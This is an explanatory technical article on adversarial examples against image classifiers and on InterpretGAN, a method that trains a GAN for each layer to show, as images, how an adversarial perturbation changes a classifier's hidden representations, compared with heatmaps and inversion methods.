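# Explaining adversarial perturbations layer by layer with a generative model

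## Adversarial examples and the difficulty of reading hidden layers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen to make the classifier err, and the changed picture is an adversarial example. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found such an example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one classifier got no digits right under adversarial changes that left them easy to read. The same classifier still got 51% right under much heavier random noise, which made the digits barely readable to a person.

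In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on CelebFaces, a collection of celebrity photographs, to label each face female or male. They then changed a photograph of a woman by at most 2/255 per pixel, which is two steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The changed photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it male.

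The label doesn't show where in the network the classification went wrong, or whether the change there involved the hair, the jaw, or nothing a person could name. Comparing the two photographs doesn't help either, because the difference between them looks like faint static. InterpretGAN, the method of Zheng and colleagues, turns the output of each layer back into a natural-looking face. For the attacked photograph, the faces made from the early layers have altered eyes and nose. A beard appears in later layers, and later still short black hair replaces the woman's long blond hair. It is harder to tell whether these faces fairly represent what happens inside the classifier.

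### The classifier and its layers

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the layer before. One can cut the chain after any layer and write the whole classifier $f$ as two functions, one applied after the other:

$$f(x) = f_{post}(f_{pre}(x)), \qquad l = f_{pre}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_{pre}$ is the part of the network up to and including the chosen layer, and $f_{post}$ is the rest. The output of $f_{pre}$, $l$, is the latent representation of $x$ at that layer. In a convolutional layer, which slides small learned filters across its input, $l$ is a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly each filter responded at each place. In the fully connected layers near the end, $l$ is a list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues use a VGG16 face classifier, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed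 by three fully connected layers, and cut it after each block and each fully connected layer.

Anyone who has the network can print out $l$, but its values come with no explanation of what they represent. In the network that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines, the last convolutional layer passes on 9,216 numbers for a single picture. The first layer acts directly on pixels, so its filters can be displayed as small images, but the higher layers cannot be viewed as directly.

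Szegedy and colleagues examined a layer one unit (a single number in the layer) at a time, looking for the images that made each unit largest. The images for a given unit shared something visible, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit. But the images that maximized a random weighted sum of all the units had just as much in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning is probably represented in the space of activations as a whole and not in single units. If so, an interpretation of a layer should be based on all of $l$ at once.

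### How an attack finds the perturbation

The perturbation $\delta$ is the solution of a maximisation problem:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the right label $y$ a low probability. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

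$\mathcal{S}$ is usually defined by a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value: $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) ties this limit to the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. The CelebFaces attack uses 2/255, only twice that size.

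They also show how such tiny changes can add up. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and move each value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit $\varepsilon$ stays the same however large the picture is, while the effect grows with $n$. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ the sum can shift by about 385 times the average weight. (Researchers dispute whether this is the real reason why adversarial examples exist.)

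The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest perturbation that works. Even so, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

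Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. It recomputes the gradient each time, and whenever a step leaves the allowed set it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point (the projection $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached a similar loss each time. They therefore conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better. Zheng and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps on the woman's photograph.

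Adversarial training defends a classifier by training it on adversarial examples generated against its current weights $\theta$. It minimises the worst loss within $\mathcal{S}$ instead of the loss on clean images: $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an early version using FGSM reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

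### What heatmaps can and cannot show

The common tools for explaining a single classification produce a heatmap, an overlay on the input whose brightness shows how much each pixel counted towards a label. The simplest is the saliency map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which plots the size of the class score's gradient with respect to each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

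A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit at all. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

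$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ over all pixels, so they account for the whole difference in output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It similarly divides the difference in output among the pixels, but does so by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passing the differences back through the network.

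Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. This test can show whether a classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings.

None of these methods describes what the network found at the pixels it relied on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example closer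 to the woman's photograph. A classifier sorted three faces into three age groups, and the heatmaps for all three marked the eye region. Closer analysis linked the youngest label to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. An attacked face could pose the same problem. If the eyes count towards "female" before the attack and towards "male" after it, the two heatmaps may hardly differ.

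A heatmap can also start from a hidden layer, as in Grad-CAM. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a chosen layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result still shows only locations in the image, and does so more coarsely than a heatmap computed at the input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), a newer work on integrated gradients, also defines the goal as a score for each input feature.

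Zheng and colleagues ran saliency maps, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion on both clean and attacked images. The maps picked out important pixels in clean images, but the researchers found nothing in the maps of attacked images that explained the wrong label. This was a modest test because they judged the maps by looking at sample images, but the result is what one would expect from how the methods work.

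Achtibat and colleagues find the feature maps that contributed most to a decision and show other pictures in which the same maps mattered, so that a person can guess what each map represents. This helps explain what the network detected, but it assumes that single feature maps have a meaning of their own, which the experiment with random weighted sums gives some reason to doubt. A generator instead uses the whole latent representation to produce one picture.

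### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained together so that one of them learns to produce images like those in a given collection. (The word "adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.) The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the collection and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The standard objective is

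$$V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right]}_{\text{real images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{generated images}}$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it, written $\min_G \max_D V$. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can lower $V$ only by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the discriminator as trying to make $D(G(z))$ "approach 0" while the generator tries to bring it close to 1. In practice, each round of training updates the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images, then updates the generator using the gradient backpropagated through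 the discriminator.

This contest pulls the generated images towards the training data for a simple reason. As long as they differ from real ones in some regular way, say in the texture of skin, the discriminator can learn to use that difference, and its gradient then shows how to change the generator so as to remove it. The paper on GANs by Goodfellow and colleagues makes the argument exact. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images. For a fixed generator the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{data}(x) / (p_{data}(x) + p_g(x))$, and with it the objective becomes

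$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{data} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so the generator is optimal when $p_g = p_{data}$. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for every input. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks have limited capacity, and a badly balanced training run can end with a generator that turns many different inputs into the same image.

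InterpretGAN replaces the random vector $z$ with the latent representation $l$. The generator then outputs an explanation image, and the discriminator makes it look like a face even when $l$ comes from an attacked photograph. But the standard objective rewards images only for looking real, so a generator could satisfy it by ignoring $l$ and producing convincing faces at random. InterpretGAN therefore adds an interpretability term that ties each image to the classifier's label.

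### The method in four steps

Once each layer has its own trained generator, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Run the clean image through the classifier up to the chosen layer and keep the output, $l = f_{pre}(x)$.
2. Feed $l$ to the generator for that layer, which returns the explanation image $\hat{x} = G(l)$.
3. Do the same with the attacked image $x + \delta$, using the same generator.
4. Repeat this at every layer and set the two rows of explanation images side by side. The first layer at which they differ in something a person can name, such as a beard, is a candidate for the place where the perturbation began to alter what the classifier uses.

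## Choosing what the image should show: everything in the layer or only what the classifier uses

A layer's output usually holds more than the classifier needs to choose a label. A network that only has to tell women from men may still pass on the colour of the wall behind them. Anyone who turns a latent representation into an image must decide whether the image should show everything in the layer or only what is relevant to the label. The older methods are meant to reconstruct the whole input, whereas InterpretGAN is meant to show what the classifier uses. The two approaches can produce very different images from an attacked photograph.

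### Reconstruction by optimising pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images without a generator. Given a latent representation $l$, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the layer gave nearly the same output. Leaving out a constant that rescales the pixel values, the image they looked for is

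$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \; \underbrace{\frac{\|f_{pre}(x)-l\|_2^2}{\|l\|_2^2}}_{\text{match the layer}} + \underbrace{\lambda_\alpha \|x\|_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}}_{\text{look like a natural image}}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two representations, relative to the size of $l$. The other two terms are a prior, here an assumption about natural images that does not come from the classifier. The norm, with $\alpha = 6$, keeps pixel values within a normal range. The sum penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. With $\beta = 1$ the reconstructions had isolated bright spikes. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed them but washed out the edges.

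The method needs a prior because a layer maps many different images, including some that resemble no photograph, to almost the same output. A longer follow-up, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), calls the goal a "natural pre-image", meaning a natural-looking image whose representation has a desired property, such as being close to $l$.

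They tested the method on a close copy of AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They then reconstructed 100 other photographs and measured the distance between each reconstruction's representation and the target representation, as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two photographs. This error rarely exceeded 20%, and it was 8.5% at the last layer. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts of the original in new arrangements. For example, a flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

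A low error does not guarantee a recognisable picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the prior, the reconstructions still matched the layers closely but hardly resembled natural images. At the last layer, dividing the smoothness weight by 100 even lowered the error from 8.5% to 5.3%. Matching $l$ therefore constrains the image's appearance only loosely, and much of that appearance depends on the prior.

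### Reconstruction with a trained decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to do the inversion. Such a network is a generator, usually called a decoder when its only task is to reconstruct the input. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while optimising the pixels takes about 6 seconds.

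Training minimises the average squared pixel error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - G(l)\|^2$. The generator that does this best returns an average:

$$G^*(l) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x \mid f_{pre}(x) = l\,\right]$$

This is the mean of all natural images that the layer maps to $l$, weighted by how common they are. It is clear for features that $l$ determines, such as the colour of the sky, because all these images share them. Blur marks what the layer has discarded, such as the exact position of a twig, which varies between the images.

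The decoders recovered colours and the rough position of objects even from AlexNet's last layer, which outputs only one score per class. Reconstructions by pixel optimisation from the same depth looked sharper but lost both colour and position. The two groups used nearly identical networks, so a colour missing from a reconstruction may have been lost by the method rather than by the layer.

A decoder can also add things that $l$ does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on HOG features, an older hand-designed description of an image that records only the directions of its brightness edges. They computed the features from grey images, so the decoder added colours based on what it had learned from its training photographs. It often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, but sometimes produced the wrong colour.

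Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, then set out to remove the blur. Pixel error is a poor measure of likeness, as they show with a pattern of black and white stripes. If a generator draws the stripes perfectly but one stripe's width too far to the side, its error is twice that of a plain grey image. Their loss adds two further terms:

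$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{feat}\,\|C(G(l)) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_{adv}\log D(G(l)) \;+\; \lambda_{img}\,\|G(l)-x\|^2$$

$C$ is a layer of an image network, such as AlexNet itself, so the first term compares the two images by their features. These features change little under small shifts but are sensitive to edges and textures. On its own, this term produced fine-grained artefacts, again because many unnatural images share the features of a natural one. The second term uses a discriminator $D$ to rule those images out. The pixel term remains because it stabilises training.

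With all three terms, the reconstructions from AlexNet's fully connected layers became sharp and realistic, but harder to interpret. Where $l$ leaves several arrangements of detail possible, the discriminator pushes the generator to draw one convincing arrangement instead of the average. Readers can then no longer use blur to tell which details came from the layer.

### Showing only what bears on the label

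InterpretGAN keeps the discriminator but replaces the comparison to the photograph with the interpretability term, which rewards a matching label. The generator can then leave out whatever does not affect the label, so Zheng and colleagues expect the image to differ from the photograph. In one of their examples, a woman's hat turns into hair over successive layers. In another, the microphone a man holds in front of his face is gone after the first two convolutional blocks, and the explanation image shows a complete face.

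Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier filters out what is irrelevant to gender, but the images alone do not establish that. The objective does not reward the generator for drawing a hat that the layer still encodes, so the hat could vanish from the image while remaining in $l$. This possibility is worth taking seriously because colour and position could be recovered with the decoders at a depth where one might expect little besides the class, although that was in a different network and the face classifier may behave differently. Training a decoder on the same layer of the face classifier would help to settle the question, because if the decoder can redraw the hat, the layer has not discarded it.

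For a clean photograph, reconstruction gives the fuller account of a layer. For an adversarial example, showing only what the classifier uses becomes more useful, because we need to explain why the label changed when the image looks the same.

### Why an attacked image can reconstruct as the clean one

A perfect reconstruction would not reveal an attack. The method tries to match the latent representation of the attacked photograph $x+\delta$, which the photograph itself matches exactly, yet to a person that photograph looks like the clean one. The better a method recovers its input, the less difference a viewer will see between the clean and attacked rows.

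Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) ran this comparison in *FDA* ("Feature Disruptive Attack"), using the inversions to argue that existing attacks leave room for a new one. Their classifier was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the same architecture as the face classifier of Zheng and colleagues but with 1,000 classes instead of two. They used a version of PGD that lowers the loss for the class the classifier considered least likely, rather than simply pushing the image away from its right label. This drives the prediction towards something unrelated to the photograph.

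They then inverted several layers with the pixel optimisation of Mahendran and Vedaldi, adding a step that splits the gradient into coarse and fine detail and evens out the strength of each, which improves the look of the result. At every layer shown, the picture from the attacked image was very similar to the picture from the clean one. The same was true of a late layer of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier, under a PGD attack.

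This evidence consists of example pictures, which Ganeshan and colleagues judged by eye. They also measured how far the attack moved the representation entering the final classification layer, using 1,000 images and changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. They used the cosine distance between the representations before and after the attack, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the attack towards the least likely class, the average distance was 0.49 in Inception-V3, equivalent to an angle of about 60 degrees, and 0.60 in ResNet-152, another standard classifier. So the representation near the output had changed a lot, even though the inversions suggested little change.

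This is partly because the label depends on a small share of the information in a layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this for AlexNet's last layer. They reconstructed the photograph with the five largest class scores set to zero, and then from those five alone. The reconstruction depended little on the top five and mostly on the 995 smaller scores. An attack can therefore change the winning class while leaving much of the information about the scene intact.

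This cannot be the whole explanation, given how far the representations moved. The smoothness prior probably matters too. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that adversarial perturbations consist of finely structured noise that hardly ever occurs in natural images. An inversion with a prior against such noise may suppress it and return the smooth scene that fits best. Or the optimisation may reproduce a faint version of the noise, since a prior that squares the differences between neighbouring pixels penalises small differences only lightly. The viewer would overlook this faint noise, just as in the attacked photograph, and again see the original scene.

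Unlike inversion methods, a generator with InterpretGAN's aim is not rewarded for recovering the scene, so the part of $l$ that carries the label will shape the image most. If the attack has moved that part towards "male", the generator would naturally draw a male face, even if the layer still encodes the long blond hair. The inversions can therefore stay unchanged while the explanation images drift, because they show different parts of the same representation.

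The two results are not a controlled comparison, however. They come from different classifiers and attacks, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare InterpretGAN with an inversion.

The choice depends on what one wants to know about the attack. Reconstruction can show that the original content is still present at a layer, which matters if another system will use that layer's output, but it is poor at showing what the attack changed. An image focused on the label can show a change, but a beard in that image does not mean that the layer has lost the woman's face. This kind of image also depends more on the generator, which must supply the hair, skin and background of a complete face whether or not $l$ specifies them.

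### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, object to all inversions that add a prior or train a separate network. They consider the results "not fully faithful to the model" because one can no longer separate the classifier's effect from that of the added prior or network.

The objection is stronger against some methods than others. A smoothness prior contains no information about faces, so a beard in an image inverted with one would have to come from the latent representation. A decoder trained on photographs has learned which things usually appear together, as with the green grass. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their decoders random vectors with roughly the statistics of real ones, the decoders for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic images. A generator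 trained with a discriminator on celebrity photographs has an even stronger prior, because its training penalises anything that does not look like such a photograph. InterpretGAN is therefore among the methods most open to the objection.

Simply leaving out the prior does not work for an ordinary classifier. Engstrom and colleagues took two photographs, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$, and changed the source until its representation in the second-to-last layer matched that of the target:

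$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|f_{pre}(x_1+\delta) - f_{pre}(x_2)\|_2$$

In a standard network, the resulting image still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched the target's. A viewer cannot tell from such an image what information the layer contains.

With an adversarially trained classifier, by contrast, the result resembled the target in its main features, whichever photograph the optimisation started from. This also held when it started from random noise, and for photographs of things outside the training classes. When Engstrom and colleagues forced the image to stay close to the source, they could not match the target's representation well. A close match required changes much larger than those used in the adversarial training. In such a network, images with similar representations seem to have similar visible content, so the inversion looks natural without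 outside help.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean photographs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with standard training labelled 76.13% of the clean test photographs correctly, and one with adversarial training labelled 57.90% correctly. On an easier version with nine broad classes, the figures were 98.01% and 92.39%.

A more basic problem for the study of adversarial examples is that the inversion explains a different classifier. Engstrom and colleagues attacked both nine-class networks with PGD, limiting the total length of the change to 3.0 (about 2/255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture). The standard network kept an accuracy of 4.74% and the adversarially trained one 81.91%. Studying a network that mostly withstands the attack reveals little about why the standard one fails. The method also still involves a prior. As the paper's title indicates, Engstrom and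 colleagues regard adversarial training itself as a prior, which acts on the features a classifier learns instead of on the image afterwards.

### Projecting the layer back through the classifier

In the preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) tries to avoid an image prior while keeping the original classifier. Shu takes one feature map of a layer at a time and sends it backwards through the network by multiplying it by the transposed derivatives of the earlier layers, the same operation backpropagation uses to compute gradients. The raw result is mostly unusable, so Shu normalises the signal at several points on the way back and applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. The reconstruction is the sum of the resulting images, weighted by how active each feature map was.

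Training adjusts only the scales and offsets, to make the reconstruction match the input. These few numbers cannot store what a face or a lawn looks like, so the method can invent far less content than a generator can. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the reconstructions scored 41.7 out of 100 for structural similarity to the input. In Shu's runs of the older methods, a trained decoder scored 15.9 and pixel optimisation with a smoothness prior scored 7.5.

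The comparison favours the new method, however, because that method does not work from $l$ alone. Shu computes the derivatives of the earlier layers at the input, and they depend on which units the input activated in those layers. Information from below the chosen layer can therefore affect the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi had made the same point about an earlier backward projection by Zeiler and Fergus, which needs data from several intermediate layers. Such a method shows how an output was produced, and only indirectly what the output preserves.

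Shu changes what the image shows by changing the weights in the sum. Weighting each feature map's image by the map's activity reconstructs the whole scene. Weighting it by the classifier's own coefficient for a class gives a picture concentrated on the main object. The feature maps that count for the class and those that count against it both still show the background, but it largely cancels when the two groups are added with their signs. This held for four convolutional networks but not for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

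One could apply the same procedure to an attacked photograph, once with the right label's coefficients and once with the wrong label's. Shu's main experiments cover clean images and ordinary corruptions, not adversarial examples. The method aims to reproduce the photograph it starts from, so it would probably show which parts of the woman's face count towards "male", as a heatmap does, rather than add a beard.

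## Training a GAN to turn a layer's output into an image

Zheng and colleagues trained one generator per layer, which meant eight for the face classifier and seven for an MNIST classifier with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The classifier stays fixed, and each generator receives only $l$, not the photograph.

The early layers output a great many numbers, which makes a GAN slow to train. Zheng and colleagues therefore place a small compression network $C$ between the layer and the generator, so the explanation image is

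$$\hat{x} = G(C(l)), \qquad l = f_{pre}(x)$$

In effect $C$ is the first part of the generator, and $G(l)$ is short for the two together.

### The objective

Zheng and colleagues extend the standard GAN objective with the interpretability term, which ties the image to the classifier's label:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{l}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(l))\right)\right]}_{V(D,G)} \; - \; \lambda\, I(G(l), f(x))$$

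$V$ is the standard part, with $l$ in place of random numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the classifier's label by seeing the explanation image. To define it, let $Y$ be a label drawn at random with the probabilities that the classifier outputs for the original. If $f(x) = (0.9, 0.1)$, then $Y$ is "female" nine times out of ten. The mutual information is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the image minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

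$$I(\hat{x}; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{x})$$

The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label $Y$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and two equally frequent labels have an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, or one bit.

The idea of adding mutual information to a GAN comes from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*. They gave the generator the usual random numbers plus a short code meant to control something visible, such as which digit appears. The generator in a standard GAN can ignore the code, so they added a reward for mutual information between the code and the image. On MNIST, with a code of ten equally likely values, the mutual information soon reached its maximum of 2.30 nats. It stayed low when they trained the same kind of GAN without the reward.

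InfoGAN measures this with an extra network, trained alongside the generator, that predicts the code from the image. Because the two networks train together, any visible feature can come to represent a code value. In the MNIST experiment, each value mostly came to represent one digit, but Chen and colleagues had to look at the images to find out which. InterpretGAN instead uses the classifier under study. This classifier does not adapt to the generator, so the generator has to produce an image that the classifier labels "female".

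### From mutual information to cross-entropy

Nobody can compute the mutual information directly during training, so Zheng and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. Write $f_y(x)$ for the probability the classifier gives to label $y$. Expanding the conditional entropy gives

$$I(\hat{x}; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid \hat{x}) \log p(y \mid \hat{x})\right]$$

The difficulty lies in $p(y \mid \hat{x})$. It is the average of the classifier's outputs over all originals that the generator turns into $\hat{x}$, and to compute it one would have to find them all. The classifier's output on the explanation image, $f_y(\hat{x})$, is easy to obtain. Adding and subtracting its logarithm changes nothing and splits the sum into two parts:

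$$I(\hat{x}; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Bigg[\underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid \hat{x}) \log \frac{p(y \mid \hat{x})}{f_y(\hat{x})}}_{\text{KL divergence},\; \geq\, 0} + \sum_y p(y \mid \hat{x}) \log f_y(\hat{x})\Bigg]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. What remains is the lower bound $L_I$. It still contains $p(y \mid \hat{x})$, but only as a weight in an average. Averaging over explanation images and then over the labels of their originals is the same as averaging over the originals directly:

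$$L_I(G) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigg[\underbrace{-\sum_y f_y(x) \log f_y(G(l))}_{\text{cross-entropy}}\Bigg] \;\leq\; I(\hat{x}; Y)$$

The cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, with the classifier's own output on the original image as the target. $H(Y)$ does not depend on the generator because the classifier is fixed. Maximising the bound therefore trains the generator to produce an explanation image on which the classifier's output matches its output on the original.

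In each round of training, the classifier computes $l$ and $f(x)$ from a photograph and then labels the explanation image $\hat{x}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy passes back through the classifier to the pixels of $\hat{x}$ and then to the generator's weights, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The objective doesn't use the true label. If the classifier mistakes a photograph of a woman for one of a man, the generator is trained to produce an explanation image that the classifier also labels as a man, which is appropriate when the aim is to explain errors.

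### A worked example

Suppose women and men are equally frequent, so $H(Y) = 0.693$. For every woman the classifier outputs $f(x) = (0.9, 0.1)$, and for her explanation image $f(G(l)) = (0.8, 0.2)$. For men the numbers are the other way round. The bound is

$$L_I = 0.693 + 0.9 \ln 0.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.693 - 0.362 = 0.331$$

If the two outputs matched exactly, it would be

$$L_I = 0.693 + 0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$$

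The difference of 0.037 nats is the KL term that the derivation dropped.

The term also penalises an explanation image that the classifier labels female with more confidence than it did the original. With $f(G(l)) = (0.99, 0.01)$, for example, the bound falls to 0.224. To avoid the penalty, the image must produce the same confidence as well as the same label.

Now suppose the generator draws a man for every woman and a woman for every man, with outputs of (0.1, 0.9) where the original had (0.9, 0.1). The true mutual information is still 0.368, because anyone who knows about the swap can recover the label from the image, but the bound drops to −1.390. Maximizing the bound, which contains the fixed classifier, therefore pushes the image's label to agree with the original's, while maximizing mutual information alone would not.

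### Architecture and training

Zheng and colleagues trained the generators with progressive GAN, a procedure that Karras, Aila and colleagues designed for large images in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). At high resolution, a discriminator can easily tell generated images from real ones, and its gradient may then give the generator little useful direction. Progressive GAN avoids this by starting with images of 4 by 4 pixels and later adding layers to both networks that double the resolution. The influence of the new layers rises gradually from zero while the old layers keep learning. The generator therefore learns the rough layout of a face before its details. In short training runs on celebrity faces at 128 by 128 pixels, growing the networks reduced the measured distance between generated and real image patches from 9.28 to 4.28 thousandths.

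InterpretGAN's settings for the two datasets are as follows. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and an iteration is one update on a batch of them.

| | MNIST | CelebFaces |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained for 10 epochs | VGG16, trained for 7 epochs |
| Size of explanation image | 32 × 32 | 128 × 128 |
| Scales | Four: 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide | Six: 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide |
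| Training of each generator | 6 epochs at each of the first three scales, 12 at the last | 48,000 iterations at the first scale, 96,000 at each of the other five |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 1 | 1 |

Each scale of the generator has two convolutional layers, and upsampling layers connect the scales. The discriminator has the same structure in reverse. A generator for faces needs 528,000 training iterations in all, so the eight face generators need about 4.2 million. This training is the method's main practical drawback, and one has to repeat it for every new classifier.

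The generators for a dataset all have the same architecture. Only the compression network differs from layer to layer, and all its convolutions use 3 by 3 filters.

| Layer | Compression network |
|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional layer 1 | Three convolutions (64, 128 and 256 filters), each followed by average pooling, then a fully connected layer |
| MNIST, convolutional layer 2 | Two convolutions (64 and 128 filters), each followed by average pooling, then a fully connected layer |
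| MNIST, convolutional layer 3 | Two convolutions (128 and 256 filters), each followed by average pooling, then a fully connected layer |
| MNIST, convolutional layer 4 and all fully connected layers | One fully connected layer |
| CelebFaces, block 1 | Four convolutions (128, 256, 512 and 512 filters), each followed by average pooling |
| CelebFaces, block 2 | Three convolutions (256, 512 and 512 filters), each followed by average pooling |
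| CelebFaces, block 3 | Two convolutions (512 filters each), each followed by average pooling |
| CelebFaces, block 4 | One convolution (512 filters), followed by average pooling |
| CelebFaces, block 5 | One convolution (512 filters) |
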